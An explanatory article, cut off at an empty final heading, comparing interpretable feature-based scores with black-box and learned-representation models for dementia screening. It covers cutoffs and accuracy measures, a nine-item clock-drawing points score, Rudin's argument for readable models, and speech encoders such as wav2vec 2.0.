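# Interpretable behavioural-feature classifiers and black-box models in clinical screening: what transparency does and does not guarantee

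## What screening tools measure and how they decide

Automated clinical screening uses software to identify people who may have a condition, such as dementia, autism or depression, from a recording of something they said or did. A person might name animals for a minute, describe a picture, draw a clock or answer a virtual interviewer on a laptop. Some tools reduce the recording to behavioural features, which are named quantities that a clinician could observe and check, such as the number of words a person recalled after ten minutes. Others rely on learned representations, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw speech, text or video. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. Researchers disagree about which kind of tool deserves trust, and much of the disagreement is about how much it matters that a person can follow the steps from recording to result.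 Dementia is a good place to start, because clinicians already score standard tests for it by hand.

### Screening and diagnosis

Screening comes before diagnosis. *NHS screening explained*, a guide from Britain's National Health Service, defines it as "identifying apparently healthy people who may have an increased chance" of a disease, and compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and the rest, who have a raised chance of the condition, are offered further tests. Some of them do not have it (false positives), and some of those who passed through do (false negatives). According to a companion page, *NHS and commercial health screening tests* (2023), screening tests "do not provide a diagnosis", and people who already have symptoms should see their doctor instead.

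Clinicians diagnose dementia using far more evidence than a minute of speech, and their diagnosis is the reference standard against which researchers judge a screening tool. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *PROCESS-2*, released speech recordings from 400 people in the United Kingdom: 50 with dementia, 150 with mild cognitive impairment and 200 healthy. Mild cognitive impairment is the stage between normal ageing and dementia. Urian, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum*, define it as decline beyond what a person's age and education would predict, but too slight to disrupt daily life much. For the *PROCESS-2* patients from memory clinics, clinicians typically drew on history, cognitive testing, blood tests and a brain scan, and they saw no computer analysis of the speech.

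Dementia researchers use the word "screening" more loosely than the NHS does. Many of the patients in PROCESS-2 were already being evaluated for suspected impairment, so a tool that works on them is classifying people who already have a known concern, which is a different task from screening apparently healthy people. Whether to screen older people without symptoms is unsettled. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms, and published a *Final Research Plan* (2025) for an update.

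Four measures of accuracy come up constantly:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random affected person above a random unaffected one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

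Moving a test's cutoff to raise its sensitivity lowers its specificity. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* reports both for a 30-point test on which lower scores are worse. Flagging everyone who scored 28 or less caught 88.7% of the patients whom fuller testing found impaired in at least one mental ability (sensitivity), but cleared only 39.5% of the others (specificity). With the cutoff at 21, sensitivity fell to 23.7%, specificity rose to 97.8%, and positive predictive value rose from 35.1% to 80.0%. A single accuracy figure for a tool therefore means little without its cutoff.

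Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that sensitivity and specificity should mostly be used to describe how a test performs against its reference standard. Predictive values are more useful in screening, where nobody yet knows who has the condition, though they change with how common the condition is.

### Two tests that clinicians score by hand

The 30-point test in that example is the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). It takes about ten minutes and covers orientation, memory, attention, language, visuospatial ability and executive function (planning and mental control). *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hong Kong version item by item. Knowing the date and place earns up to six points, and recalling five words after about five minutes earns up to five. Drawing a clock, naming three pictured animals and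 subtracting sevens from 100 earn up to three each. Listing about eleven or more animals in a minute earns one point. In other versions, the person instead lists words that begin with a given letter.

The cutoff between a normal and a worrying total is a convention, and it has changed. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* reports that the original MoCA validation study used a cutoff of 26 and caught 90% of people with mild cognitive impairment. A later meta-analysis of 55 studies recommended 24. Education and culture both affect MoCA scores, and Urian and colleagues note that researchers have questioned the usual adjustment for schooling. People can therefore disagree about what a total means even when the test is completely readable.

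Delayed recall of a word list is a narrower test. In the Hong Kong List Learning Test, an assessor reads out 16 words three times, and the person repeats as many as possible after each reading. The assessor asks for the words again without warning after 10 and 30 minutes, and each score is the number of correct words. Kang and colleagues chose these two delayed trials because rapid forgetting over these intervals distinguishes people with mild Alzheimer's disease from healthy older people particularly well.

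### One answer, two routes

The animal-naming task is simple enough to trace through a screening tool from start to finish. *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (Sam Devahi, Priyadarshinee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instruction as "Please name as many animals as you can in a minute." Healthy adults between 50 and 70 name about 21, according to norms cited in *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment*. People with mild cognitive impairment name fewer. *Neuropsychological Diagnostic Tools in Mild Cognitive Impairment* pooled six studies and found a difference of about one standard deviation (effect size −0.99), though its size varied widely between studies.

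Kang and colleagues print one such answer in Cantonese with an English translation. With false starts and repeats, the person says mouse, cow, cat, dog, sheep, an unfinished "cam", moth, giraffe, elephant, horse, goat and turtle.

On the first route, a person or a program counts the animals. Here a language model listed them, completed "cam" to "camel", and arrived at twelve. That is above the threshold of eleven, so the answer earns one MoCA point towards a total that is compared with a cutoff. The model also mistakenly passed the counting function a list with a thirteenth entry, a bear, which nobody had mentioned. The error does not change the point in this case, and anyone with the transcript can find it in seconds.

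Even an accurate count depends on the scoring rule. *Age and sex differences in cognitive performance* explains that the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging scores the task in two ways. The strict rule credits only distinct species, while the lenient rule credits every different animal name. Without the half-word "cam", the Cantonese speaker has eleven animals and no margin for losing another.

The second route does not need the count. *CCMAN* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on English recordings from 843 people who did this task and thirteen others. If the Cantonese speaker had answered in English, the steps would run roughly as follows. Speech-recognition software transcribes the one-minute recording and marks when each word began and ended. A text model turns each word into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning, and an audio model adds 768 numbers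 for how it sounded. Another six numbers describe the wording, four describe the pauses, and 386 describe how far the meaning has shifted since the previous word. That makes 1,548 numbers per word, or more than 18,000 for twelve words.

The network then compresses and mixes these numbers, averages them over the whole answer, and appends three summary statistics about pauses and shifts in meaning. A classifier uses the result to assign a label such as "healthy" or "impaired". No clinician could look at one of the 768 audio numbers and say what the patient did to make it high. But the network's input keeps information that a count loses. Two people who each name twelve animals get the same count, even if one names them at a steady pace and the other in a burst followed by forty seconds of silence.

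### Recording, measurement and decision

Interpretable classifiers and black-box models both involve recording, measurement and decision. The recording step produces an audio file and covers the task, the microphone and any cleaning of the sound. The measurement step turns the file into features, which may be counts or learned representations. The person or software that does this is the feature extractor. The decision step turns the features into a label. A step is open if an outsider can see how it works and check it, and opaque otherwise. An open step can be followed by an opaque one.

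The recording step affects what later steps can find. The PROCESS-2 participants used their own laptops and tablets, and Pahar and colleagues converted every file to a single channel, a common sampling rate and a standard loudness. Sam Devahi and colleagues removed the silences before extracting audio features, but acknowledged that the pauses might have held clues to the speaker's cognitive state. Both groups documented what they did, so their recording steps are open. If a company kept its noise filtering secret and deleted the original audio, its recording step would be opaque even if a clinician counted every word in the filtered audio.

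A screening tool can also combine transparent measurements with an opaque decision process. For each of three speaking tasks, Sam Devahi and colleagues computed 14 named language features, such as filler words per second and the proportion of pronouns. A reader can check any of these against the transcript. The researchers then fed the 42 resulting numbers into a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, and nobody can follow that vote as a line of reasoning.

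In *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) worked with the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a German test whose decision step is adding up subtest scores. Each of nine subtests yields 0 to 3 points, and a total of 5 to 8 out of 27 indicates mild cognitive impairment. For the recall subtests, their simplest program compared the transcript with the list of expected objects and counted the missing ones. A second version fed that count and the internal numbers of Whisper, a speech recogniser, into a neural network that produced a corrected score. Adding up the corrected scores keeps the decision step transparent, although the measurement is now opaque. In a third version, a network also estimated the total, which made the decision step opaque too.

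The transcript in that study was itself produced by a neural network, Whisper. On delayed recall, Whisper's larger version had a word error rate of 42.5%, yet the count of missing objects correlated at 0.96 with the experts' count, presumably because it depends only on the object words. Although nobody can follow how Whisper arrived at a word, anyone can check that word against the recording. A 1,280-number representation from the same software can't be checked this way. An auditable decision is one whose inputs and steps someone else can verify against the record, so being able to check a model's output may matter more than understanding how the model produced it.

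### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is one whose steps from inputs to decision a person can follow in full. In a black-box model, those steps are too complex to follow or are kept secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model.

Kang and colleagues built an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same test scores. The interpretable model is a fixed rule that a doctor can apply by hand and a patient can dispute. It flags anyone who scores below the 16th percentile for their age and education on a 13-point spoken part of the MoCA, or more than one standard deviation below the norm on either delayed-recall trial. For someone in their seventies with four to six years of schooling, the 16th percentile is 7.8 points, so a score of 7 triggers a flag and 8 does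 not. With more than twelve years of schooling, the cutoff is 9.5.

Their second model is a support vector machine, which learns its decision from training cases. In the form they used, its score for a new person is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

Here $x$ is the new person's list of scores, $x_i$ is the list for a past case, $y_i$ is that case's label (+1 or −1), and $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly a past case loses influence as it grows less similar to the new one, and $b$ shifts the total. The model flags the person if the result is positive. By the definitions above, this model is a black box, because its decision is a weighted sum of similarities to as many as 334 training cases, which no clinician could follow as an argument. Kang and colleagues distinguish it from black boxes because every input is a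 named quantity, such as words recalled.

SHAP is a method that divides a prediction among the input features according to their average marginal contribution. Applied to this model, it ranked delayed recall highest, which fits clinical experience. The ranking is a post-hoc explanation that credits each feature with a share of the result, whereas a fixed rule is itself the reasoning that produces the result.

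Some tools also give explanations in prose. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), a language model correctly labels an animal-naming answer as Alzheimer's disease and writes out reasons, including trouble finding words and repeated animals. A clinician can compare those reasons with the transcript, but they don't make the network that produced the label any more readable. The word "interpretable" is also used loosely in the full title of the CCMAN paper, where it refers to findings about groups, such as that pause lengths varied more among people with impairment than among healthy speakers. A clinician can understand that finding without being able to trace why the network flagged a particular patient.

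Advocates of interpretable models hold that a decision about a patient should follow steps a clinician can check, and that an explanation fitted afterwards is no substitute. Defenders of learned representations reply that clinicians should trust a tool if it performs well on new patients, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Others would keep the black box and add explanations, hoping that clinicians will use them to catch its errors. Kang and colleagues favour combining language models, which interpret what the patient said, with fixed functions, which do the counting. They think models that go directly from transcript to label lose construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after.

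## The case for deciding from observed behaviour

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for choosing interpretable models over black boxes with added explanations, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which is about courts and lenders as much as clinics. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had earlier helped to build a readable screening score from clock drawings. That study measured how much accuracy was lost by making the score readable, and its data have a weakness that nobody could find by reading the score.

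### Rudin's argument

Rudin criticises explanations that come from a separate, simpler model fitted to imitate the black box. If the imitation were perfect, a hospital could use it instead of the black box, so in practice it must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box on 90% of patients misdescribes it on the other 10%, and Rudin thinks this is enough to undermine trust in both models.

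Anyone can run a black-box model and the model built to explain it on the same patient and see whether their answers match. It is harder to tell whether they match for the same reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the approximation roughly matched COMPAS's answers by using race, which COMPAS did not use. Similarly, an explanation of a dementia screen might attribute a flag to poor recall when the network had picked up an older-sounding voice, which tends to go along with poor recall.

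Rudin also argues that complicated models lead to mistakes in ordinary use. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain an error. At the same rate, a score with nine inputs would have an error on about 9% of forms, and the person being scored could check all nine. Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. In a clinic, a doctor who can see that a score deducts a point for slow drawing can ignore that point when the patient has a sore wrist.

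Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on data that already come as meaningful features, such as ages, counts and test scores. This may be because many different models fit the same data almost equally well, and some of them are simple. Rudin calls the common objection that readable models are less accurate a myth for this kind of data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed mistakes in the data that the team could then fix.

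Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on raw images and sound, though her group has built interpretable image classifiers, which compare parts of a picture with known examples. She also accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. Both would allow a black box that is clearly more accurate, so their effect depends largely on the size of the accuracy gap for the task.

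### A clock drawn with a digital pen

Clock drawing is a useful task for measuring that gap, because clinicians have scored it by eye for more than fifty years. The person draws a clock showing ten past eleven on a blank page (the command clock) and then copies a printed one (the copy clock). In *Learning classification models of cognitive conditions from subtle behaviors* (2015), Souillard-Mandar, Davis, Rudin and colleagues used a ballpoint pen that recorded its position every 12 milliseconds, to within 0.005 cm. The pen captured the finished drawing and how the person drew it, including every pause.

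The team had collected 3,541 tests over seven years and kept only each person's first, which left 2,169. To study screening for memory impairment, they compared 206 people who had Alzheimer's disease or amnestic mild cognitive impairment (the form that mainly affects memory) with 406 healthy volunteers. Software labelled each pen stroke as part of a digit, a hand or the clock face, and people reviewed the labels.

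From the labelled strokes, the team computed several sets of features:

- Pen features come from the recording, and many would be hard or impossible to measure by eye. They include pen speed, the share of time with the pen off the paper, and the pause before the first hand.
- Clinician features come from existing scoring systems, such as how far the hands point from the correct digits.
- Simplest features are ones that the team expected different clinicians to judge alike, such as whether a digit is missing or a hand has an arrowhead.

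The existing scoring systems were also the benchmark, but their wording is vague. One refers to "slight errors in the placement of the hands" without saying how slight. The team turned seven of these systems into code with help from clinicians, who suggested starting values of 15 and 30 degrees for errors in the hands. They then searched for the thresholds that gave each system its best AUC, so that a poor choice of thresholds wouldn't understate how well the old systems could perform.

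### From clinicians' criteria to a points score

Clinicians also told the team that a usable model would need features that are quick to measure and come out the same whoever measures them. They wanted the calculation to be about as short as the existing ones, which have 8 to 15 rules on average. The team therefore aimed for fewer than 20 features, combined either by adding points or by following a list of if-then rules. Users should also be able to understand and explain the reason for a decision, so if two features predict about equally well, the model should use the one that is easier to understand. For instance, the time taken to draw the command clock is easier to understand than the combined time for both clocks.

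The team wrote these preferences into the problem that the computer solved. A points score gives each feature $j$ a whole number of points, $\lambda_j$, and most features get zero. Leaving out some technical details, the computer looks for the points that minimise

$$\frac{C_+}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\psi_i \;+\; \frac{C_-}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\psi_i \;+\; \sum_j \left(C_0 + C_1 u_j\right)\mathbf{1}[\lambda_j \neq 0]$$

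The first two terms count errors. $\psi_i$ is 1 if the score misclassifies person $i$ or classifies them correctly by too small a margin, and 0 otherwise. $y_i$ is their true group, and $N$ is the number of people. The constants $C_+$ and $C_-$ set the relative weights of missing a patient and flagging a healthy person.

The last term penalises complexity. Every feature with nonzero points adds a penalty of $C_0$, plus $C_1 u_j$, which the team intended to be larger for features built from other features. A feature is kept only if it prevents enough errors to outweigh its penalty. With 600 people, error weights of 1 and a penalty of 0.01, it would have to prevent more than six errors.

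Finding the best whole-number points is computationally hard, and people who build such scores by hand usually add and drop items and round the weights. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months doing this for a screening questionnaire for adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder before a later algorithm of the same family helped finish it.

For the clock test, the team limited the algorithm to ten features. Using only the simplest features, it produced a nine-item score on which a total below 10 predicts memory impairment.

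| Clock | What the drawing shows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Command | All digits present, not repeated, and in the correct order around the face | +5 |
| Command | Hour hand present | +5 |
| Command | All non-anchor digits in the correct eighth of the face | +1 |
| Command | Crossed-out digits | −3 |
| Command | Two hands not present | −1 |
| Command | More than 60 seconds to draw | −1 |
| Command | Minute hand points to the 10 | −6 |
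| Copy | All non-anchor digits in the correct eighth of the face | +4 |
| Copy | Repeated numbers | −3 |

The anchor digits are 12, 3, 6 and 9. A perfect pair of drawings earns 5 + 5 + 1 points for the command clock and 4 for the copy, a total of 15, and the person is cleared. If the only error is that the minute hand on the command clock points to the 10, presumably because the instruction contains the word "ten", the pair loses six points and the person is flagged with a score of 9.

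### What a clinician can check and dispute

Anyone with the two drawings and the drawing time can redo this calculation and check whether the software misread a stroke. *THink*, a 2014 report by Davis, Libon and colleagues from the same project, describes a program that colours in the parts of the clock it has recognised and replays the drawing as a film. In the report's example, the program missed the top of a 5 because the person had drawn it too far from the rest, and the user could fix this by dragging the stroke into the right folder.

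The program recognised more than 96% of digits in healthy people's clocks. If its errors were independent, nearly four clocks in ten could still contain at least one misread digit. If the software wrongly records a command-clock digit as missing, the nine-item score drops by at least five points, so the human review matters.

Clinicians can also dispute the weights. Since 15 is the maximum, a minute hand at the 10 always leads to a flag, however good the rest of the drawing is. A clinician might object that this mistake isn't specific to memory disorders. When Souillard-Mandar and colleagues compared the healthy volunteers with patients who had vascular cognitive disorders (impairment linked to the brain's blood supply), 79% of the people who made the mistake were patients.

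A mistake in drawing a clock may not always be a sign of illness either. *Generational differences in clock drawing test performance* (2026) reports on 92 adults screened to exclude conditions affecting cognition. Those aged 18 to 42 were over four times as likely as those aged 43 to 77 to make errors such as misplaced hands. The researchers had expected this because clocks with hands are becoming less common. This objection is weak for a patient who is 80 now, but it will get stronger as younger generations age.

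The score's treatment of missing hands is odder. A clock without an hour hand loses five points for the missing hand and one for not having two hands, so it scores 9 and is flagged. A clock without a minute hand loses only one point and passes with 14. The algorithm selected these weights because they worked on the data, and a clinician could reasonably ask for a better justification.

The time limit looks easier to defend. *Diagnostic value of digital clock drawing test* (2019) reports average times of 43 seconds for healthy people, 69 seconds for people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, and 105 seconds for people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Times varied a lot within each group, but the item is worth only one point and can't flag an otherwise perfect drawing.

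The team also produced a rule list, which a clinician reads from the top until a rule applies. The percentages in the list are the estimated chance of memory impairment in the study's own mix of patients and volunteers.

1. If the minute hand on the command clock points within 15 degrees of the 10: 94%.
2. Otherwise, if that minute hand is present and drawn outwards from the centre, and all non-anchor digits on the command clock are in the correct eighth: 16%.
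3. Otherwise, if all hands are present with arrowheads pointing outwards, and more than five non-anchor digits on the copy clock are in the correct eighth: 24%.
4. Otherwise, if the command clock took more than 40 seconds: 92%.
5. Otherwise, if the copy clock took less than 20 seconds: 12%.
6. Otherwise: 33%.

Reading the list shows that it gives a strange result for someone who draws an accurate clock but pulls the minute hand inwards from the rim, leaves off the arrowheads and takes 41 seconds. The first three rules don't apply, so the fourth puts the chance of impairment at 92%. At 39 seconds, the estimate would have been 12% or 33%, depending on the copy clock. Yet 41 seconds is slightly faster than the healthy average in the 2019 timing study. Most people who reached the fourth rule had presumably drawn much worse clocks.

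Rudin expects readable models to expose flaws like this one, which a careful reader can find in a few minutes. The most accurate model in the clock study pooled 500 decision trees. It could contain many similar flaws, and they would be much harder to find.

### What each restriction cost

The team tested every model on people left out of its training data. They split the data into fifths, trained on four, tested on the remaining one, and averaged the results over the five possible test sets. The main results for distinguishing people with memory impairment from healthy volunteers were as follows.

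| Features available | Form of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | Best of six standard machine-learning methods | 0.93 |
| Simplest | Best standard machine-learning method | 0.83 |
| 200 selected from all | Points score with at most 20 items | 0.83 |
| Simplest | Rule list | 0.82 |
| Simplest | Nine-item points score | 0.78 |
| Those in existing systems | Best existing manual system, automated | 0.73 |

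Giving up the pen's detailed measurements lowered the AUC more than making the model readable did. With no limit on the model's complexity, moving from all features to the simplest ones lowered the AUC by 0.10. Out of 100 pairs of one patient and one volunteer, the model would rank about 17 the wrong way round instead of 7. With only the simplest features, switching to a readable model lowered the AUC by a further 0.01 for the rule list and 0.05 for the points score.

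With the richer features, a readable points score of up to 20 items reached 0.83, which is 0.10 below the best model. So Rudin's claim that simple and complex models perform alike holds for the rule list on simple features, but not for the points score on rich ones. Restricting the score to a few items with whole-number points caused some of this loss of accuracy. Regularised logistic regression, also a weighted sum but without those limits, scored 0.88 on all features.

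A readable model is not necessarily a well-chosen one, either. CART, a standard 1984 method that grows a single decision tree, could use every feature but only matched the nine-item score, at 0.78.

The smaller gaps may be noise. Each test fifth held about 120 people, about 40 of them patients, and the standard deviation of the AUCs across fifths was typically 0.06 to 0.10. A difference of 0.10 between averages is probably real, while 0.05 is doubtful and 0.01 means very little.

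The comparison with existing systems also needs care, because clinicians did not score these drawings by hand. The 0.73 is the AUC for the team's automated version of a manual system. Other researchers have published AUCs as high as 0.79 for manual clock scoring, on different patients. The nine-item score is less vague and may well be an improvement, but its lead of 0.05 applies only to this dataset and these automated versions.

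### Where the patients and volunteers came from

All 406 healthy volunteers came from the Framingham Heart Study, an American project that has followed the same people, and later their children, since 1948. Trained examiners had judged them cognitively intact. The 206 patients each qualified in at least one of three ways: a neuropsychologist and a neurologist had agreed on the diagnosis, test results pointed to it, or a research study had accepted them under its diagnostic criteria. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues don't report the ages or education of the two groups, or mention matching them.

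Jagannathan, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Digital clock assessment in South Asian setting*, gave a later version of the clock-drawing test to 303 adults in Delhi and Chennai. People over 70 scored 21.3 points lower on a 100-point scale than people aged 50 to 60, and people with less education also scored lower. If the American patients were older or had less schooling than the Framingham volunteers, some of what the models learned reflected age or schooling.

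An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether slow drawing reflects memory problems or age. If it depended only on age, 10% of 65-year-olds and 30% of 80-year-olds might take more than a minute. With volunteers of about 65 and patients of about 80, slow drawing would then be three times as common among the patients, and an algorithm could reasonably deduct a point for it. The item would look the same as it does in the table above, so the auditor would need the ages of the two groups to see the problem.

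Other differences between a hospital and a research study could have the same effect. A patient referred for testing may be more anxious than a volunteer at a routine visit, and anxious people might pause more.

Rudin is more optimistic about spotting such problems. She cites a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient, and says the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model. That is plausible for a feature with no medical meaning, but slow drawing has one, so a clinician who saw it in a score would have no reason to be suspicious.

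It is hard to say how much the recruitment mattered. Davis and colleagues did match for age in their 2014 report, and got an AUC of 0.76 for Alzheimer's disease against healthy people, far below the later 0.93. But they also used different features and methods, so matching can't explain the whole gap and may explain little of it.

The 2015 study also included the harder task of separating people with memory impairment from everyone else in the database, including patients with other conditions. The best AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 on this task, and points scores without the pen's measurements did about as well as the best manual system, at just under 0.70. Part of the drop must come from other conditions that resemble memory impairment, and part could come from having many patients in the comparison group.

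### Digital clock tests since then

The pen-and-paper research became a commercial product, DCTclock. Souillard-Mandar, Penney and colleagues (2021), in *DCTclock*, replaced the human labelling of strokes with a neural network and a set of rules. The software computes named measures such as the longest pause, the speed of the pen and the roundness of the clock face. Regression models combine these into eight scales, covering four abilities on each of the two clocks, and then into a total score from 0 to 100. The team accepted a small loss of accuracy in order to drop measures that clinicians found opaque.

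At a cutoff of 60, DCTclock had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 90%. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the Mini-Mental State Examination, a longer, widely used test. The recruitment problem remained, because the impaired people were all patients at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts and the unimpaired people were all Framingham volunteers. The training and testing halves had the same average age, but the paper doesn't compare the ages of patients and volunteers.

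Several of the researchers had founded or worked for the company that developed DCTclock. Linus Health, a Boston firm, later bought the company. A 2022 research protocol, *Description of the Method for Evaluating Digital Endpoints in Alzheimer Disease Study*, describes the software's algorithms as "proprietary". The 2021 paper defines the measures but doesn't print their weights, so a clinician can't recompute a total by hand, as they can with the nine-item score. A secret formula counts as a black box even if it would be readable once published. DCTclock's measurements are therefore readable, but outsiders can only partly check its decision step.

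By 2026, Linus Health had built DCTclock into a three-minute test called the Digital Clock and Recall. *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* explains that the person repeats three words, draws the two clocks on an iPad and then recalls the words. An assistant without special training can give the test, and the US Food and Drug Administration lists it as a medical device. In *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening* (2026), primary care providers supervised the test during appointments, and a cloud-based algorithm calculated a total score from 0 to 5.

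The evidence from ordinary clinics is still limited. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Implementing a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (2025) describes a trial of the company's tests with patients aged 65 and over in seven primary care clinics. The trial had no comparison group, so it could show whether clinics can run the tests but not whether patients benefit from them.

*Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* (2025) found that the digital test agreed strongly with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment among 114 primary care patients. All of them had already scored in the borderline or impaired range on the digital test, so the study can't show how many impaired people the test misses. The company Linus Health (2026) claimed in a May announcement that its own products meet or exceed accuracy criteria recommended by an industry initiative on Alzheimer's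 disease.

DCTclock performed much worse in the Indian study, where Jagannathan and colleagues found an AUC of 0.669. The best cutoff for their participants was about 37, instead of the usual 60. Even with a cutoff of 38, DCTclock flagged about 42% of participants, while 17% were impaired according to the reference test.

The reference was the Mini-Cog, another brief screening test that makes errors, which must have lowered the AUC. Jagannathan and colleagues also drew all participants from the same community study, so a model could not improve its AUC by distinguishing clinic patients from research volunteers. We can't tell from the study how much each of these factors contributed to the low AUC, or how much was due to differences in schooling and familiarity with tablets.

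Other researchers have moved from named features to representations learned from the drawing. In *Perioperative Artificial Intelligence Driven Integrated Modeling of Surgeries* (2025), a neural network compressed each clock drawing into ten numbers, which the researchers used to help predict how patients would fare in hospital. They could still interpret some of the numbers, such as those representing the size of the clock and the angle between its hands.

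In *A Vision Transformer Approach for Fully Automated and Scalable Dementia Screening*, Bone, Freedman and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on 54,027 images of finished clock drawings. They tested it on a separate group from Toronto, in which 522 people had dementia and 340 had normal cognition. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 76.5%, compared with 74.3% for hand-scored features. Three earlier neural networks did worse than the hand-scored features. All of these networks used only the finished drawing, not the pauses and pen speeds that a digital pen records.

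## The case for learned representations and proof by testing

Bone and colleagues' network learned its features from the clock drawings, without a list from clinicians. Developers do much the same with speech, text and faces, usually starting from a large pretrained network. They hope the network will detect signs of illness that nobody has named. Philosophers and doctors who defend such tools compare them to drugs that doctors trust because of trials, without knowing how the drugs work.

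### How a recording becomes a list of numbers

Developers call the large network an encoder. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) describes a version of one encoder, wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours of recorded English. The network learned to identify hidden stretches of the audio from the sound before and after them. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) summarises how two other encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, are trained. For HuBERT, software first sorts short pieces of sound into groups, and the network then predicts the group of each hidden piece. WavLM also learns to cope with added noise.

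This training task needs no diagnoses, so developers can use far more speech than any clinic could collect. To do well at it, a network has to represent whatever makes speech predictable, including the words, the rhythm and the speaker's voice.

In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), researchers built Alzheimer's classifiers on top of three such encoders. They converted each recording to a single channel with 16,000 samples a second. Encoders of this type then produce a list of 1,024 numbers about 50 times a second, which makes about 3,000 lists for a one-minute answer. Because recordings differ in length, the researchers averaged the lists over the whole recording, a step known as pooling. They then trained logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on the averages. If $h_t$ is the list at moment $t$ and there are $T$ moments, the two steps are

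$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar h + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's disease, $w$ holds one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers, and $b$ shifts the total. Training adjusts the weights to make $p$ high for patients and low for everyone else. With 1,024 weights and only 166 people to learn from, many sets of weights would fit the training labels perfectly, so the software also penalises large weights. The researchers set the size of this penalty by holding out parts of the training group, and then tested the finished classifier once on 71 other people.

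The decision step here is essentially a weighted sum, like the nine-item clock score, but of inputs with no agreed meaning.

Developers often leave the encoder unchanged. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) does this with wav2vec 2.0 and with a text model that turns each transcript into 768 numbers. Retraining the encoder on patient data might suit it better to the task, but *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025) notes the lack of an effective way to do this with small speech datasets. Some tools use sound and words together. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) joins the numbers from the audio and the numbers from the text into one longer list, then classifies that list.

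The same approach works for faces. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment*, recorded 86 people with major depression and 83 healthy people doing ten short tests, such as describing a picture for 45 seconds. They cut the video to match each test and used general-purpose AI models to encode the video as 8,192 numbers and the sound and transcript as 4,096 each.

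Chen and colleagues pooled by keeping each number's highest value instead of its average, which matters for brief events. If someone's expression changes for half a second in a 45-second answer, that moment contributes about 1% of the average but can set the maximum on its own.

### Signs that nobody has named

A list of named features limits in advance what a classifier can use. If two recordings have the same value on every feature, no classifier working from that list can tell them apart, however much training data it has. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* also uses 70 named features, including measures of pauses, speech rate, loudness, vocabulary and repetition. If people with early dementia slightly changed their pitch just before a word they were struggling to find, a list like this could easily miss it. A researcher could add a feature for this change, but only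 after noticing it. An encoder's numbers may already reflect it, because pitch helps to predict hidden audio.

Sam Devahi and colleagues chose Whisper's internal numbers for this reason, hoping they would reveal subtle changes in sound that accompany cognitive decline. The evidence for undiscovered signs is better in medical images. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam mention two cases in a 2021 article, which Oakden-Rayner reprints in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2022). Researchers found new signs of worsening diabetic eye disease and new X-ray features that predict knee pain by studying what neural networks responded to.

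An encoder's numbers also reflect things unrelated to illness, such as the microphone, and a classifier may use those instead. More information also does not guarantee better predictions. In Chen and colleagues' data, learned representations mostly did better than named features on video and worse on sound.

### London's comparison with drugs

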